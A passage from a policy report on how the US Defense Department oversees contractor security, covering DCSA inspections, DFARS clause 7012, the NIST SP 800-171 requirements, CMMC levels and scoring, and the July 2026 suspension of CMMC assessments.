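The delays let problems build up. DCSA officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review was late. In September 2025 the agency had 1,032 unresolved weaknesses on record, most commonly in companies' procedures and training. It had also dealt with 815 security violations during the year. Companies had reported most of these themselves, and most involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified system. Self-reporting is a good sign, but it works best for accidents, because an employee secretly working for a foreign government has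 every reason to avoid being noticed.

### What GAO found in 2018, and what changed

GAO's 2018 report found that the Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, had improved since GAO's earlier criticisms. In 2005, GAO had found that DoD couldn't be sure its oversight of companies under foreign influence was good enough. The service responded by bringing together specialists in law, business and intelligence at headquarters to study foreign owners. It had also put much of the clearance process online.

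The service's inspectors still had more work than they could handle. In fiscal year 2016, the service left about 60 percent of cleared facilities unreviewed. An average field office had eight industrial security representatives for about 470 facilities, and staff turnover added to the strain. Information security specialists said they struggled to keep up with new technology.

The Defense Security Service decided that it needed to change its approach. It wrote in *An Agency in Transition* that adversaries were successfully attacking cleared companies "at an unprecedented rate". Its inspectors had mainly checked whether a company followed the manual. In January 2018 the service began testing a new approach at four facilities. Inspectors would identify what an adversary most wanted from each company and help design a security plan to protect it. They would also use DoD's list of critical technologies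 and intelligence about threats to decide which sites to visit first.

GAO didn't object to the idea, but it found that the service hadn't settled who would do what. Contracting offices, intelligence agencies and companies all held information that the new plans would need. GAO made one recommendation, that the service work out these roles and the resources they required, and has since marked it as carried out. The service finished its transition plan in January 2019. It then merged with the government's main background investigation bureau to form DCSA, which adopted a strategy for working with the other parties in July 2020.

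The risk-based approach survives in part. DCSA now scores each facility on 17 risk indicators, and staff in most of GAO's 2025 discussion groups said critical technologies were a factor in which facilities they visited. But the shortage of inspectors has hardly eased. DCSA had 319 industrial security staff in the field in 2021 and 329 in 2025. It reviewed roughly the same share of facilities in 2025 as its predecessor did in 2016, about 40 percent.

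One change made in response to the 2018 report has created new problems. To free inspectors for the riskiest sites, DCSA moved about 5,000 facilities without classified material to a national center that oversees them remotely. In June 2025 the center had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff. All 12 of GAO's discussion groups criticized it, and one participant said it had merely "moved around a problem". The facilities overseen remotely still have employees who know classified information, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit those employees.

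In 2023 DCSA warned that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry and proposed adding 230 industrial security representatives and 164 information system specialists, among others. By September 2025 the Pentagon office above it had acted on none of its proposals, saying they lacked supporting data and a clear link to policy requirements. In April 2026 GAO recommended, and DoD agreed, that the office decide how to deal with the shortage, for example by accepting fewer reviews or sharing the work with the military services. Accepting fewer reviews would bring the policy into line with practice but would not make the companies safer.

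### Losing a clearance, and prosecution

DCSA has two main sanctions for a company that falls short. It can first invalidate the company's clearance, which stops the company from bidding for or winning new classified contracts while it fixes the problem. The company may continue existing work if the government customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information or follow the rule, DCSA can revoke the clearance, which ends its classified business. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

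Revocation could ruin a firm that makes only military radars, while a large manufacturer with mostly civilian customers would lose one line of business. Neither sanction is proportional to the damage a theft does to the country. The government also has a reason to hesitate to use them, because shutting out the only company that makes a vital part would delay its own weapons.

Individuals face harsher penalties than companies. Under the Espionage Act, an employee who gives defense secrets to a foreign government can go to prison for life or, in some cases, face the death penalty. Someone entrusted with defense information who loses it through gross negligence, or who knows of a theft and doesn't promptly report it, can get up to ten years under the same act, even if they never meant to help a spy. Lesser mistakes usually lead to discipline at work or the loss of a personal clearance, and employees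 whose jobs require a clearance can then lose those jobs.

### Which duties the program imposes

The industrial security program mainly imposes a safeguards duty and a broad reporting duty. A company must appoint the required officials, use approved safes and computers, train its staff and accept inspection. It must also report approaches and suspicions, even if nothing has gone missing. The rule's statement that "Contractors will protect all classified information" sounds like an outcome duty, but a single theft doesn't automatically cost a company its clearance, because sanctions depend on whether the company is able and willing to protect secrets and follow the rule. The program has no attacker-standard duty, so a company doesn't have to show that it could stop a particular kind of spy. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency uses threat information to choose which companies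 to visit and how to advise them.

The government keeps the parts of the job that need state powers or secret knowledge. It decides what is classified, investigates employees, assesses foreign owners, approves computer systems, gathers intelligence on hostile services and pursues spies. In the case of the recruited radar engineer, officials would have granted the clearance and would run later record checks. The company would be expected to notice odd behavior and report it, and the FBI would investigate. If the engineer gave no sign that either the company or the government could have noticed, the company would probably keep its clearance, and the country would bear the loss.

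## Unclassified defense information and the tiers of attacker

The radar maker's antenna drawings are controlled unclassified information (CUI), so its engineers can open them on ordinary office computers without government clearances. DFARS clause 7012 protects such files mainly by setting rules for the computer systems that hold them. The same requirements apply to small workshops and major weapons companies. DoD planned to make fewer than 1% of companies also prepare for a state attacker, but it suspended that plan in July 2026.

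### Information and systems under the clause

The clause protects what DoD calls covered defense information. This includes unclassified technical information with a military or space use, and DoD clarified in its final rule in the Federal Register (2016) that it includes every category of CUI. Such information is covered if DoD gives it to the company and either marks it or identifies it in the contract, or if the company collects, develops or receives it while carrying out the contract. A drawing that the radar maker's engineers produce for DoD can therefore fall under the clause even if no official has marked it.

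This leaves companies to recognize some sensitive information for themselves. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that contractors have complained that DoD marks CUI inconsistently, and that the department is considering the problem as it reviews CMMC. A company that guesses wrong either pays to protect harmless files or leaves sensitive drawings on a poorly protected computer.

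The security requirements apply to any unclassified system that handles covered information, whether the company runs the system itself or hires someone else to run it. The radar maker could keep its drawings on a small separate network so that the clause doesn't cover its payroll computers. Under *Subpart 204.73* of its purchasing rules, DoD also omits the clause from contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, such as office chairs that a company sells unchanged to its other customers.

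### Adequate security

The clause requires "adequate security," a proportional standard. For most contractors, it starts with the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for private organizations that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI).

The 110 requirements are a minimum. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* also requires a company to apply other measures when it "reasonably determines" that it may need them because of changing conditions or special circumstances. If the radar maker learned that state hackers had broken into several similar firms, it could hardly claim that meeting the 110 requirements was enough. But the company makes this judgment itself, and officials would probably find the duty hard to enforce unless a company had ignored an obvious danger.

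A company can also ask DoD's chief information officer for permission to depart from the list if a requirement doesn't fit its systems or another measure would work equally well.

Many small contractors keep their files with a cloud provider, and the clause makes the contractor responsible for choosing a suitable one. The provider must offer security equivalent to the "Moderate" standard of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, and comply with the clause's rules on reporting attacks, preserving evidence and giving DoD access. The provider has no contract with DoD, so the contractor has to get these commitments from it. A machine shop has little power to negotiate with a large cloud company and will usually have to buy a service designed for defense work.

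### Reporting within 72 hours

If the radar maker discovers an intruder on its network, it has 72 hours to report the attack to DoD through a government website. The site requires a type of digital certificate that DoD has approved, and if the company doesn't have one, it must get one within the same 72 hours.

The company must also look for signs that the intruder reached covered information. The review must identify the affected computers, user accounts and data, and cover any other part of the network the intruder may have entered. If the company finds and isolates malicious software, it sends a sample to DoD's Cyber Crime Center.

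The company then keeps copies of the affected systems and its records of network traffic for at least 90 days after the report, so that DoD has time to decide whether it wants them. If DoD investigates, the company must provide any further information or equipment the investigators need. DoD can use the results to assess the damage, for example by working out which parts of the radar an enemy now understands.

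DoD must protect a reporting company's trade secrets and identity from unauthorized release. It may share information from the report with counterintelligence investigators, organizations the attack could affect and other defense companies, so one contractor's report can help protect others.

The reporting duty has a large gap for espionage because the clause defines a cyber incident as something that happens "through the use of computer networks". That excludes an employee who photographs a drawing and sells the picture, and a stranger who offers an engineer money at a trade fair. A cleared company might have to report the stranger, but clause 7012 doesn't require an uncleared company to do so.

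### Passing the duties to subcontractors

The radar maker must put the clause into every subcontract that involves covered defense information, changing only the names of the parties. It decides whether the information a subcontractor needs still counts as covered defense information, consulting DoD if necessary. If the machine shop can work from a drawing without the sensitive details, its subcontract may not need the clause.

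A shop that does need the clause has the same duties as the radar maker and must impose them on its own subcontractors. It reports attacks directly to DoD and gives the radar maker only the number that DoD assigns to the report. Unless their contract requires more, the radar maker could know that the shop had been attacked without knowing what the attackers took.

The clause also covers companies whose transport or logistics services DoD has designated as critical to moving and supplying its forces. They must report an attack that affects their ability to provide those services, even if the attacker steals nothing.

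### Why a theft doesn't prove a breach

Under DFARS 204.7302, a provision of DoD's purchasing rules, an incident that a company reports "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that the company failed to provide adequate security or otherwise broke clause 7012. Contracting officers, who award and manage contracts, now use a renumbered version with almost the same wording, found in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

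Under the provision, a company's liability depends on its security, not on whether an attack succeeded. A contracting officer who learns of an incident must consult DoD cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied, and must treat the incident as one part of an overall assessment. If the radar maker had met all 110 requirements and had no reason to think it needed more, it fulfilled its security duty even though the drawings were stolen. If it had never implemented one of the requirements, it may be in breach.

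The protection has limits. The words "by itself" let DoD treat a theft as a reason to take a closer look, and the evidence that the company must preserve may show what it neglected. A company with poor security could therefore still be tempted not to report a theft. But failing to report is itself a breach, and the provision covers only reported incidents. It also does not excuse a company that lied to the government about its security.

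### The 110 requirements

NIST SP 800-171 divides its requirements into 14 families. The largest, access control, has 22 requirements, and the smallest, personnel security, has two. The other 12 cover audit records, system configuration, authentication, incident response, maintenance, storage media, physical protection, risk assessment, security assessment, communications, system integrity and staff training.

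Several requirements give a sense of the whole list:

- Give each employee only the access that their job requires.
- Require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a physical device, when people log in over the network.
- Keep records that allow the company to trace actions on its systems to individual users.
- Find and fix software flaws in a timely manner.
- Screen people before giving them access to systems that contain CUI.

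These are sound practices for any company with something to protect, and they block many common attacks. A stolen password is much less useful to a thief who also needs the employee's device. The requirements are quite general, though. The one on software flaws sets no deadline, and the one on screening doesn't specify what a company must check, so an ordinary background check could satisfy it.

NIST aimed for "moderate" protection on the federal scale for information security. The scale rates the impact of a loss of secrecy as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. It does not account for the strength of the attacker. Stolen radar drawings could do serious harm whether a criminal gang or a foreign government took them, but a company needs much stronger defenses against the government.

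NIST published Revision 3 of the list in May 2024, but as of December 2026 DoD still holds contractors to Revision 2. The clause as published would have applied the new version automatically, because it refers to whichever revision is in effect when DoD invites bids. On May 2, 2024, shortly before Revision 3 came out, DoD told contracting officers to specify Revision 2 instead, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024). DoD repeated the requirement when it suspended part of CMMC in July 2026, and its order remains in effect until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent rules.

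Revision 3 has 97 requirements, down from 110. NIST combined some of the old requirements, but it also added others and created a family for supplier risks. It left blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how quickly a company must fix a serious flaw, which DoD could use to set firmer deadlines. By staying with Revision 2, DoD has spared companies from preparing for one version while being tested on another. But NIST last updated Revision 2 in January 2021, so attackers have had almost six years to adapt to it.

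### Three levels, one named attacker

In the final rule that established CMMC, the Department of Defense (2024) estimated how many companies would need each of its three levels.

| Level | Information | Requirements | DoD's estimate of companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | 139,201 | 63% |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | 80,598 | 36% |
| 3 | The most critical CUI | 134 | 1,487 | 0.7% |

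The 15 requirements at Level 1 come from the general federal purchasing rules. A company must, for example, limit its systems to authorized users, escort visitors, wipe or destroy old storage media and run software that detects malicious code. It doesn't have to require a second proof of identity or train its staff to recognize phishing emails. These measures could stop a careless or opportunistic intruder but would do little against one who had singled out the company.

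Level 2 contains the full SP 800-171 list. A Level 1 company must meet all 15 of its requirements to qualify, but a Level 2 company can win a contract with a score of at least 80 percent if DoD allows it to postpone the missing items. It then has 180 days to complete them. Under the rule, outside assessors were eventually to check most Level 2 companies.

Level 3 is the only level with a stated attacker, the advanced persistent threat. Its extra requirements come from NIST SP 800-172, which NIST published in February 2021 to protect CUI that concerns critical programs or especially valuable assets. The publication lists 35 enhanced requirements for agencies to choose from, and DoD chose 24.

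CMMC's levels are roughly comparable to RAND's security levels. The 15 requirements are suited to defending against the amateurs of SL1, and the 110 against many of the professional hackers of SL2. The 134 are meant for attackers like the state groups of SL4. The match is inexact because CMMC's levels are based on what a company must install rather than on which attackers its defenses can stop, so a company could meet all 134 requirements and still lose its drawings to a state.

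DoD estimated that only about one in 150 of some 221,000 companies would need Level 3, the tier that requires preparation against advanced persistent threats. Almost 90 percent of those were small businesses, a category that in some manufacturing industries includes firms with more than 1,000 employees. The other 80,598 companies with CUI would protect it at Level 2, under requirements that NIST didn't design for such attackers. Foreign intelligence services don't limit themselves to Level 3 companies and may also want what a Level 2 company has.

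### How the enhanced requirements differ

Most of the 110 requirements describe settings and routines that block outsiders and limit what users can do. NIST assumed in SP 800-172 that a skilled attacker would sometimes get in anyway, so its enhanced requirements also aim to find intruders, restrict their movement and help the company keep working during an attack.

Some of the requirements DoD chose depend on having specialists available at all times. A Level 3 company must run a security operations center around the clock, although some staff may work remotely or on call. It must be able to deploy a response team within 24 hours of an incident. Its staff must also hunt for threats, which means searching the network in case a competent spy has evaded the security software, rather than waiting for an alert as an ordinary company would.

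Other requirements make a company adapt its defenses as threats change. The company must use intelligence about attackers to assess its risks, guide its searches for intruders and decide what to monitor. At least once a year, it must review whether its protections still work against known threats. SP 800-171 also requires companies to assess their risks and controls, but they can do so without studying any particular attacker.

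Level 3 also requires penetration tests at least once a year, in which experts try to break into the company's systems. These tests are the closest the program comes to checking whether a company can withstand an attack. But they don't have to simulate an opponent with a defined level of skill and resources, as the NRC's mock attacks on nuclear plants do.

Other requirements limit the damage from a break-in. The company must isolate sensitive systems from the rest of its network, block devices that it can't identify or that aren't properly configured, and check that nobody has tampered with its essential software. It must also have a plan for risks from its suppliers, because an attacker may put malicious code into a product before the company buys it.

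The 11 requirements that DoD left out include some of the strongest protections against insiders. NIST had suggested requiring two people to approve the most sensitive operations, so that one recruited employee couldn't act alone, and vetting staff more strictly, with repeated checks over time. DoD adopted neither for Level 3, though it did require companies to protect their systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access to CUI. Level 3 is thus better suited to stopping hackers than an employee who works for a foreign government. DoD also left out misleading intruders with false information and regularly rebuilding systems from a trusted copy, which can remove an intruder nobody has noticed.

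### The suspension of Level 3

None of the 24 extra requirements currently applies through CMMC. Level 3 was to become a regular contract requirement only in the program's third phase, and DoD halted the rollout before the second. The July suspension covers outside assessments at Level 2 and government assessments at Level 3, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Contracting officers must remove those requirements from existing contracts and invitations to bid. While the suspension lasts, the program can require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

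Clause 7012 remains in force, so contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report attacks and pass these duties on to subcontractors. Individual contracts could also set stricter security terms. DoD revised its instructions to contracting officers on September 3. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause* says the revision wrote the suspension into the purchasing rules, while Hive Systems' *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028* finds that the section on CMMC did not change. Neither security vendor reports that the revision restored Level 3.

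Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force reviewing CMMC has since set out several short- and medium-term steps to fix the program's problems. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has said that the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Such a program could still adjust defenses to the threat even if it dropped the three levels.

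### A valve maker and a submarine designer

A company that designs submarines might buy valves from a supplier with 30 employees. The designer would have classified information about the submarine's performance, which the industrial security program protects, and thousands of unclassified drawings. The supplier would have only the drawings it needs to make its valves. Under clause 7012, both companies must meet the 110 requirements, report attacks within 72 hours and keep evidence for 90 days.

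A foreign intelligence service wants the valve drawings because they could help it estimate how much noise the submarine makes. It first uses email to trick employees at both companies into giving away their passwords. If both companies have met the requirement for a second proof of identity, the passwords alone won't let the service in.

The service then gets into both networks through a flaw, unknown to anyone else, in the software employees use to connect from home. It copies files slowly to avoid attracting attention.

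If the designer had reached Level 3, its specialists would be searching for this kind of intruder and comparing network activity with what they knew of the service's methods. Its most sensitive systems would be separate from the one the service had entered. The designer might find the service in days or weeks. The supplier must also keep and review records, but the reviewer may be an outside technician who visits twice a month. The supplier could take a year to notice the theft, or might first hear about it from the FBI. The 72-hour reporting period starts only when the supplier discovers the incident, so a report that arrives a year after the theft could still be on time.

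The proportional standard of adequate security should demand more from the designer even without Level 3, because losing thousands of drawings would do more harm than losing a few. But each valve drawing is just as useful to the foreign service whichever company loses it. The 2024 rule required a subcontractor that handled CUI for a Level 3 contract to reach only Level 2, unless DoD or the designer asked for more. The designer could therefore have to meet 134 requirements to protect a drawing while the supplier had to meet only 110 to protect the same one, which would give the foreign service a reason to target the supplier first.

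The designer can reduce this risk by sending the supplier as few drawings as possible, or by letting it view them on the designer's system. DoD could also require the supplier to meet Level 3, but a firm of 30 people could hardly run a security operations center around the clock. If the firm gave up defense work instead, the Navy would need another source of valves.

### Which duties the clause imposes

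Clause 7012 requires a company to have the listed safeguards in place, to add others when it has reason to think those aren't enough, and to report attacks through computer networks. If both submarine companies had the required safeguards and reported the theft on time, neither would be in breach, even though a foreign government now had the drawings. The reporting duty is narrower than the one for cleared companies, which also covers attempts to recruit employees.

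The clause's promise of "adequate security" commits a company to proportionate measures, not to a guaranteed outcome. Under DFARS 204.7302, DoD can't treat a reported theft as enough on its own to show that a company broke that promise. Level 3 would have come closer to a duty defined by the attacker a company must resist, although a company could still have passed without proving that it could keep a state out.

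## Who checks that contractors comply

Clause 7012 sets out how a contractor must protect unclassified information but doesn't provide for routine inspections. DCSA's reviews cover classified work, so a company that does none may never see a government inspector. DoD has mostly accepted such companies' own statements that they comply. It spent six years developing CMMC, a system of outside checks, and began writing it into contracts in November 2025. It halted the rollout eight months later, before outside assessments became a regular condition of winning work.

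### Three kinds of checker

Most contractors check themselves. Their staff compare the company's systems with the requirements and post the result in a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. Under CMMC, a company that holds only federal contract information does this every year. One that holds CUI does it every three years, and a senior employee affirms each year that the company still complies. Self-assessment is cheap, and a company's own staff know its network better than an outside assessor could, but they may be reluctant to report a poor result because it could lose their employer a contract.

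Contractors hire and pay accredited private firms to assess them. A contractor that passes gets a Level 2 certificate, which lasts three years if the company keeps affirming its compliance. The assessors have no stake in the contractor's next contract, but a firm known for denying certificates might lose clients to a more lenient one. DoD tried to limit this risk. According to GAO, The Cyber AB must authorize each firm, enforce a code of conduct and rule on appeals. Government assessors must first examine the firm's own network. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

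Government assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the agency that manages DoD's contracts. Under CMMC, they conduct the Level 3 assessments. They can also assess other contractors under a separate contract clause, either by reviewing documents or by examining the contractor's systems. DoD renumbered that clause DFARS 252.240-7997 when it reorganized its rules in February 2026, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026) by the compliance company Secureframe. Government assessors have no commercial reason to go easy on a company, but they are unlikely to assess most contractors.

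| Checker | Who pays | Main weakness | Role in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own staff | The contractor | Their employer wants the contract | Required at Levels 1 and 2 |
| An accredited private firm | The contractor | The firm depends on contractors for business, and there are few such firms | Optional for DoD, though some main contractors ask suppliers for a certificate |
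| DoD's assessors | The government | They reach only selected companies | Available to DoD at any time |

### How DoD scores a company

All three kinds of checker can use the same scale, so an outsider's result can be compared with a company's own. DoD's method starts every company at 110 points, one for each requirement in NIST SP 800-171, and deducts five, three or one for each requirement the company hasn't met. A five-point gap could let an attacker seriously exploit the network or steal defense information, a three-point gap has a more confined effect, and a one-point gap has a limited or indirect one. The possible deductions add up to 313 points, so the lowest score is -203.

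Suppose the machine shop that makes parts for the radar has most of the required protections but falls short in four places:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Employees log in over the network with only a password | 5 |
| The shop doesn't fix software flaws in a timely manner | 5 |
| Its records don't show which employee did what | 3 |
| Its computers allow unlimited wrong guesses at a password | 1 |

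The shop loses 14 points and scores 96. That is above the 88 points (80 percent) needed for a conditional CMMC status, but the shop would still not qualify. With a narrow exception for encryption, a company may postpone only requirements worth one point, so the shop would have to fix the first three gaps before it could win the contract. A shop without a written security plan can't get a score at all, because an assessor has nothing to compare its systems with.

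The scale sensibly deducts fewer points for a missing visitor log than for unrestricted access to the network. But it only measures which safeguards a company has in place, so two companies with 110 points each may differ greatly in how quickly they would notice an intruder.

### How self-attestation lost credit

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to DoD's Cyber Crime Center between March 2015 and June 2018. The Secretary of Defense then asked the department's inspector general to find out whether companies were protecting controlled unclassified information as their contracts required. The resulting *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered threats from insiders and outsiders.

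The auditors selected 26 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million. Only nine had contracts that the auditors could evaluate, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) by NDIA, a defense industry association. Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019) lists shortcomings in basic protections, including multifactor authentication, strong passwords, the handling of software vulnerabilities and the use of removable media such as USB drives. Some companies also failed to document or track attacks properly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that ten companies had weaknesses, one more than NDIA says the auditors could evaluate. On either figure, the auditors seem to have found weaknesses at nearly every company they evaluated.

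Nine or ten companies are too few to show what share of the industry was failing. The audit's other main finding was that the military services and defense agencies had no process for verifying that contractors used the protections their contracts required, as the trade publication Inside Defense reported. That finding doesn't depend on the sample. The auditors suggested that contracts could give agencies the right to assess a company's network.

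Later audits found similar problems. The inspector general conducted five audits of contractors' protection of CUI between 2018 and 2023, according to National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024). One covered companies doing military research, and Inside Defense reported that they too were failing to protect the information. In late 2023, the DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarized this work. Twenty-four recommendations from earlier audits were still open, and the lack of a second proof of identity was still among the most common weaknesses, four years after the first audit and six years after the deadline for meeting the requirements.

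A contractor's own score can differ greatly from a government assessor's. LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company that worked for the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. In 2024, government assessors gave it -170, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). They had deducted 280 of the 313 points a company can lose, too many to attribute to disagreements over how to read a requirement. The case became public because the Justice Department pursued it, so LOGZONE's score is probably much worse than a typical contractor's. Still, the case shows that a company could post a perfect score and keep it for more than two years while meeting hardly any of the requirements.

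### From five levels to three

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required DoD to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors. DoD published the first version of CMMC at the start of 2020. Katie Arrington, then the chief information security officer of DoD's acquisition office, led the work. This version had five levels, and a company needed a certificate from an outside assessor at every level, even if it held nothing more sensitive than delivery schedules. Level 3, the main level for CUI, added 20 practices to the 110 requirements.

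An interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020 required contractors to post their self-assessed scores in DoD's database, which is why LOGZONE's perfect score of 110 is on record.

Companies, many of them small businesses, objected to the five levels, the number of requirements and the price of an outside assessment. GAO reviewed the program in 2021 and recommended that DoD communicate better with industry, plan how to evaluate the pilot, and develop measures of the program's results. DoD carried out all three recommendations.

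In November 2021 DoD announced a simpler design with three levels. It dropped the 20 extra practices and let companies at Level 1, and some at Level 2, assess themselves. Arrington's principle that every contractor should have to prove its compliance to an outsider had lasted less than two years, though DoD still intended to require outside assessments for most companies with CUI.

Turning the design into binding rules took four more years. A rule of October 2024 established the program. A second rule, in the Federal Register (2025), brought it into DoD's contracts. Under this rule the contracting officer enters the required CMMC level in the contract clause, and subcontractors must also post their self-assessment results and affirm that they continue to comply. The rule took effect on November 10, 2025, and started a 36-month rollout in four phases:

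1. From November 2025, companies assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2.
2. From November 2026, companies that need a Level 2 certificate get one from a private assessor.
3. From November 2027, government assessors examine companies at Level 3.
4. In the last phase, the requirements apply in full.

The first phase made self-assessment a condition of winning a contract and added the yearly affirmation. It changed little about who did the checking, because contractors had been scoring themselves since 2020. Under the second phase, outside assessors would have checked tens of thousands of companies.

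### Too few assessors

GAO warned in March 2026 that there might not be enough outside assessors. As of December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed their own government assessment and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. The firms could draw on 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead a team.

DoD's 2024 rule assumed that about 76,600 companies would need a Level 2 certificate from a private firm. Certificates last three years, so the program would require about 25,500 assessments a year once it was fully running. By the end of March 2026 there were 103 authorized firms, according to Secureframe, so each would have to complete about five assessments a week. Only 1,074 companies had a certificate by then, about 1.4 percent of those that would need one. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party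 Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported experts' view that the program needed thousands of assessors rather than around 100.

The shortage might have eased as growing demand gave firms a reason to train more assessors. GAO criticized DoD for having no plan for what to do if they didn't. The department's planning documents covered six of the seven elements that GAO expects in a strategy, including goals, resources and responsibilities. They covered only part of the seventh, outside factors that could stop the program from reaching its goals. GAO named three such factors: the number of assessors, the possibility that small companies would leave defense work rather than pay for certification, and changes to the NIST requirements.

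DoD officials told GAO that they hadn't studied these factors because they were outside the department's control. If problems arose, senior officials could waive the assessment requirement for particular contracts. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of a program meant to verify compliance. DoD policy also ruled out waivers for work that only cleared contractors could do, so subcontractors on some of the most sensitive projects would have had to find an assessor no matter how long the wait. GAO recommended that the department document the outside factors and develop ways to deal with them, and DoD agreed.

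The people who write the contracts also needed training, because a company gets the wrong kind of check if the program office asks for the wrong CMMC level. CMMC's managers thought that 70 percent of the relevant staff, about 113,000 people, should take an introductory course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 people had completed it.

### The July 2026 suspension

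Four months after GAO's report, DoD suspended the second phase of the rollout, due on November 10, 2026, and the later phases. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, signed the order on July 10, and the department announced it on July 13 in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). The department's main reason was that the cost and paperwork of certification were driving companies out of defense work. Davies also said there weren't enough assessors to meet the November deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

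Contracting officers must remove the requirement for the suspended assessments from existing contracts at the next modification or before extending the contract (Jenner & Block, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). Clause 7012 and the self-assessments stayed in force, and DoD kept its power to assess contractors itself, either in person or by examining documents.

Private certification also continued. The Cyber AB announced that assessments, training and examinations would remain available to companies that wanted them. Some large contractors had set their own rules. In April, L3Harris Missile Solutions had told suppliers whose work required certification to prove they had it by July 30. Three days after the suspension, Elbit Systems of America urged its suppliers to keep improving their security and to ask their buyers before canceling an assessment. Secureframe points out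 that DoD's order doesn't make a main contractor drop a requirement it set for its own reasons. A supplier may therefore still need a certificate to satisfy its customer, even though the government no longer asks for one.

Davies set up a task force to review the whole program in 60 days and write up its findings in about 15 more. It drew on DoD's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, among others, as well as the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies didn't name its members but promised to make the report public. The outcome could range from small adjustments to an overhaul, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Officials declined to rule out canceling CMMC.

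DoD invited comments until August 14. Five of its seven questions concerned cost and administrative burden. Another was about which of the 110 requirements reduce risk most, which Jenner & Block reads as a hint that DoD might no longer require all 110. DoD received more than 1,100 responses, with over 10,000 pages of documents, and more than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some degree of reform (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The responses are a useful measure of how contractors feel about the program but weak evidence about security, because the companies that answered were largely those that would have had to pay.

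The Small Business Administration's advocacy office told the task force that small firms' most common concern was uncertainty over what counts as CUI. Main contractors that can't tell which drawings are sensitive may impose CMMC on all their suppliers to be safe. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, also wanted DoD to fix these problems but opposed postponing or weakening the requirements.

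Some contractors thought DoD's revised instructions of September 3 postponed CMMC until 2028, but Hive Systems disagrees. The task force's reform steps, which Federal News Network reported in late October, came about a month later than Davies's timetable implied. November 10 has passed, and as of December 2026 the suspension appears to remain in place. DoD relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments.

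### Arrington's and Davies's positions

Arrington returned to DoD under the second Trump administration and for a time carried out the duties of chief information officer, the post Davies now holds. A month after the suspension, she defended her program in Nextgov's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). She argued that contractors had been able to promise basic security without backing it up, and that foreign states noticed this before Washington did. She opposes loosening the requirements because, she says, those states and the criminal gangs they tolerate have since become faster and better funded.

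Arrington accepts that DoD targets the program poorly. Two subcontractors doing nearly the same work can face different assessments because officials decide case by case what counts as CUI. Some small firms then pay to protect harmless data, while others with sensitive data get a lighter assessment. She would use AI to compare contract language with the information that reaches subcontractors, and leave the final decision to a contracting official. She also wants the Small Business Administration to lend small firms money for security, because few banks know how to judge such a loan.

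Davies starts from a different weakness, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security." She wants continuous checks that keep pace with the threat instead of single-day assessments. She thinks CMMC burdened small and medium-sized companies far too heavily. She also objects that it protects data but does little for factory machines, which an enemy could attack to stop production. Such an attack is a real danger to a valve maker, but a different one from the theft of its drawings.

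Davies's objection to single-day assessments is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the self-assessments she left in place, which are also periodic and which nobody outside the company confirms. Until DoD has a continuous system, the pause removes the independent check without shortening the time between checks. Davies acknowledged the assessors' concern about how DoD would prove that companies follow the rules, and said the department still had to resolve it.

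Arrington has the stronger evidence on whether companies can be trusted to grade themselves, including the 2019 audit and LOGZONE's score. She has a weaker answer to the shortage of assessment firms. Better targeting would exempt some companies from assessment, but the 103 firms could handle the rest only if it exempted most of them. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on private assessment, told the task force that it would support cutting duplicate paperwork and resolving inconsistent readings of the requirements. Those changes could let each firm assess more companies without ending outside assessment.

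The government is moving to extend self-attestation beyond defense. In June 2026 the body that writes the general federal purchasing rules again proposed requiring nearly all federal contractors with CUI to protect it. Contractors would have to meet the newer Revision 3 of the NIST requirements, but they would attest to their own compliance, with no private or government assessment. Officials hope to finish the rule before the end of 2026.

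### The False Claims Act

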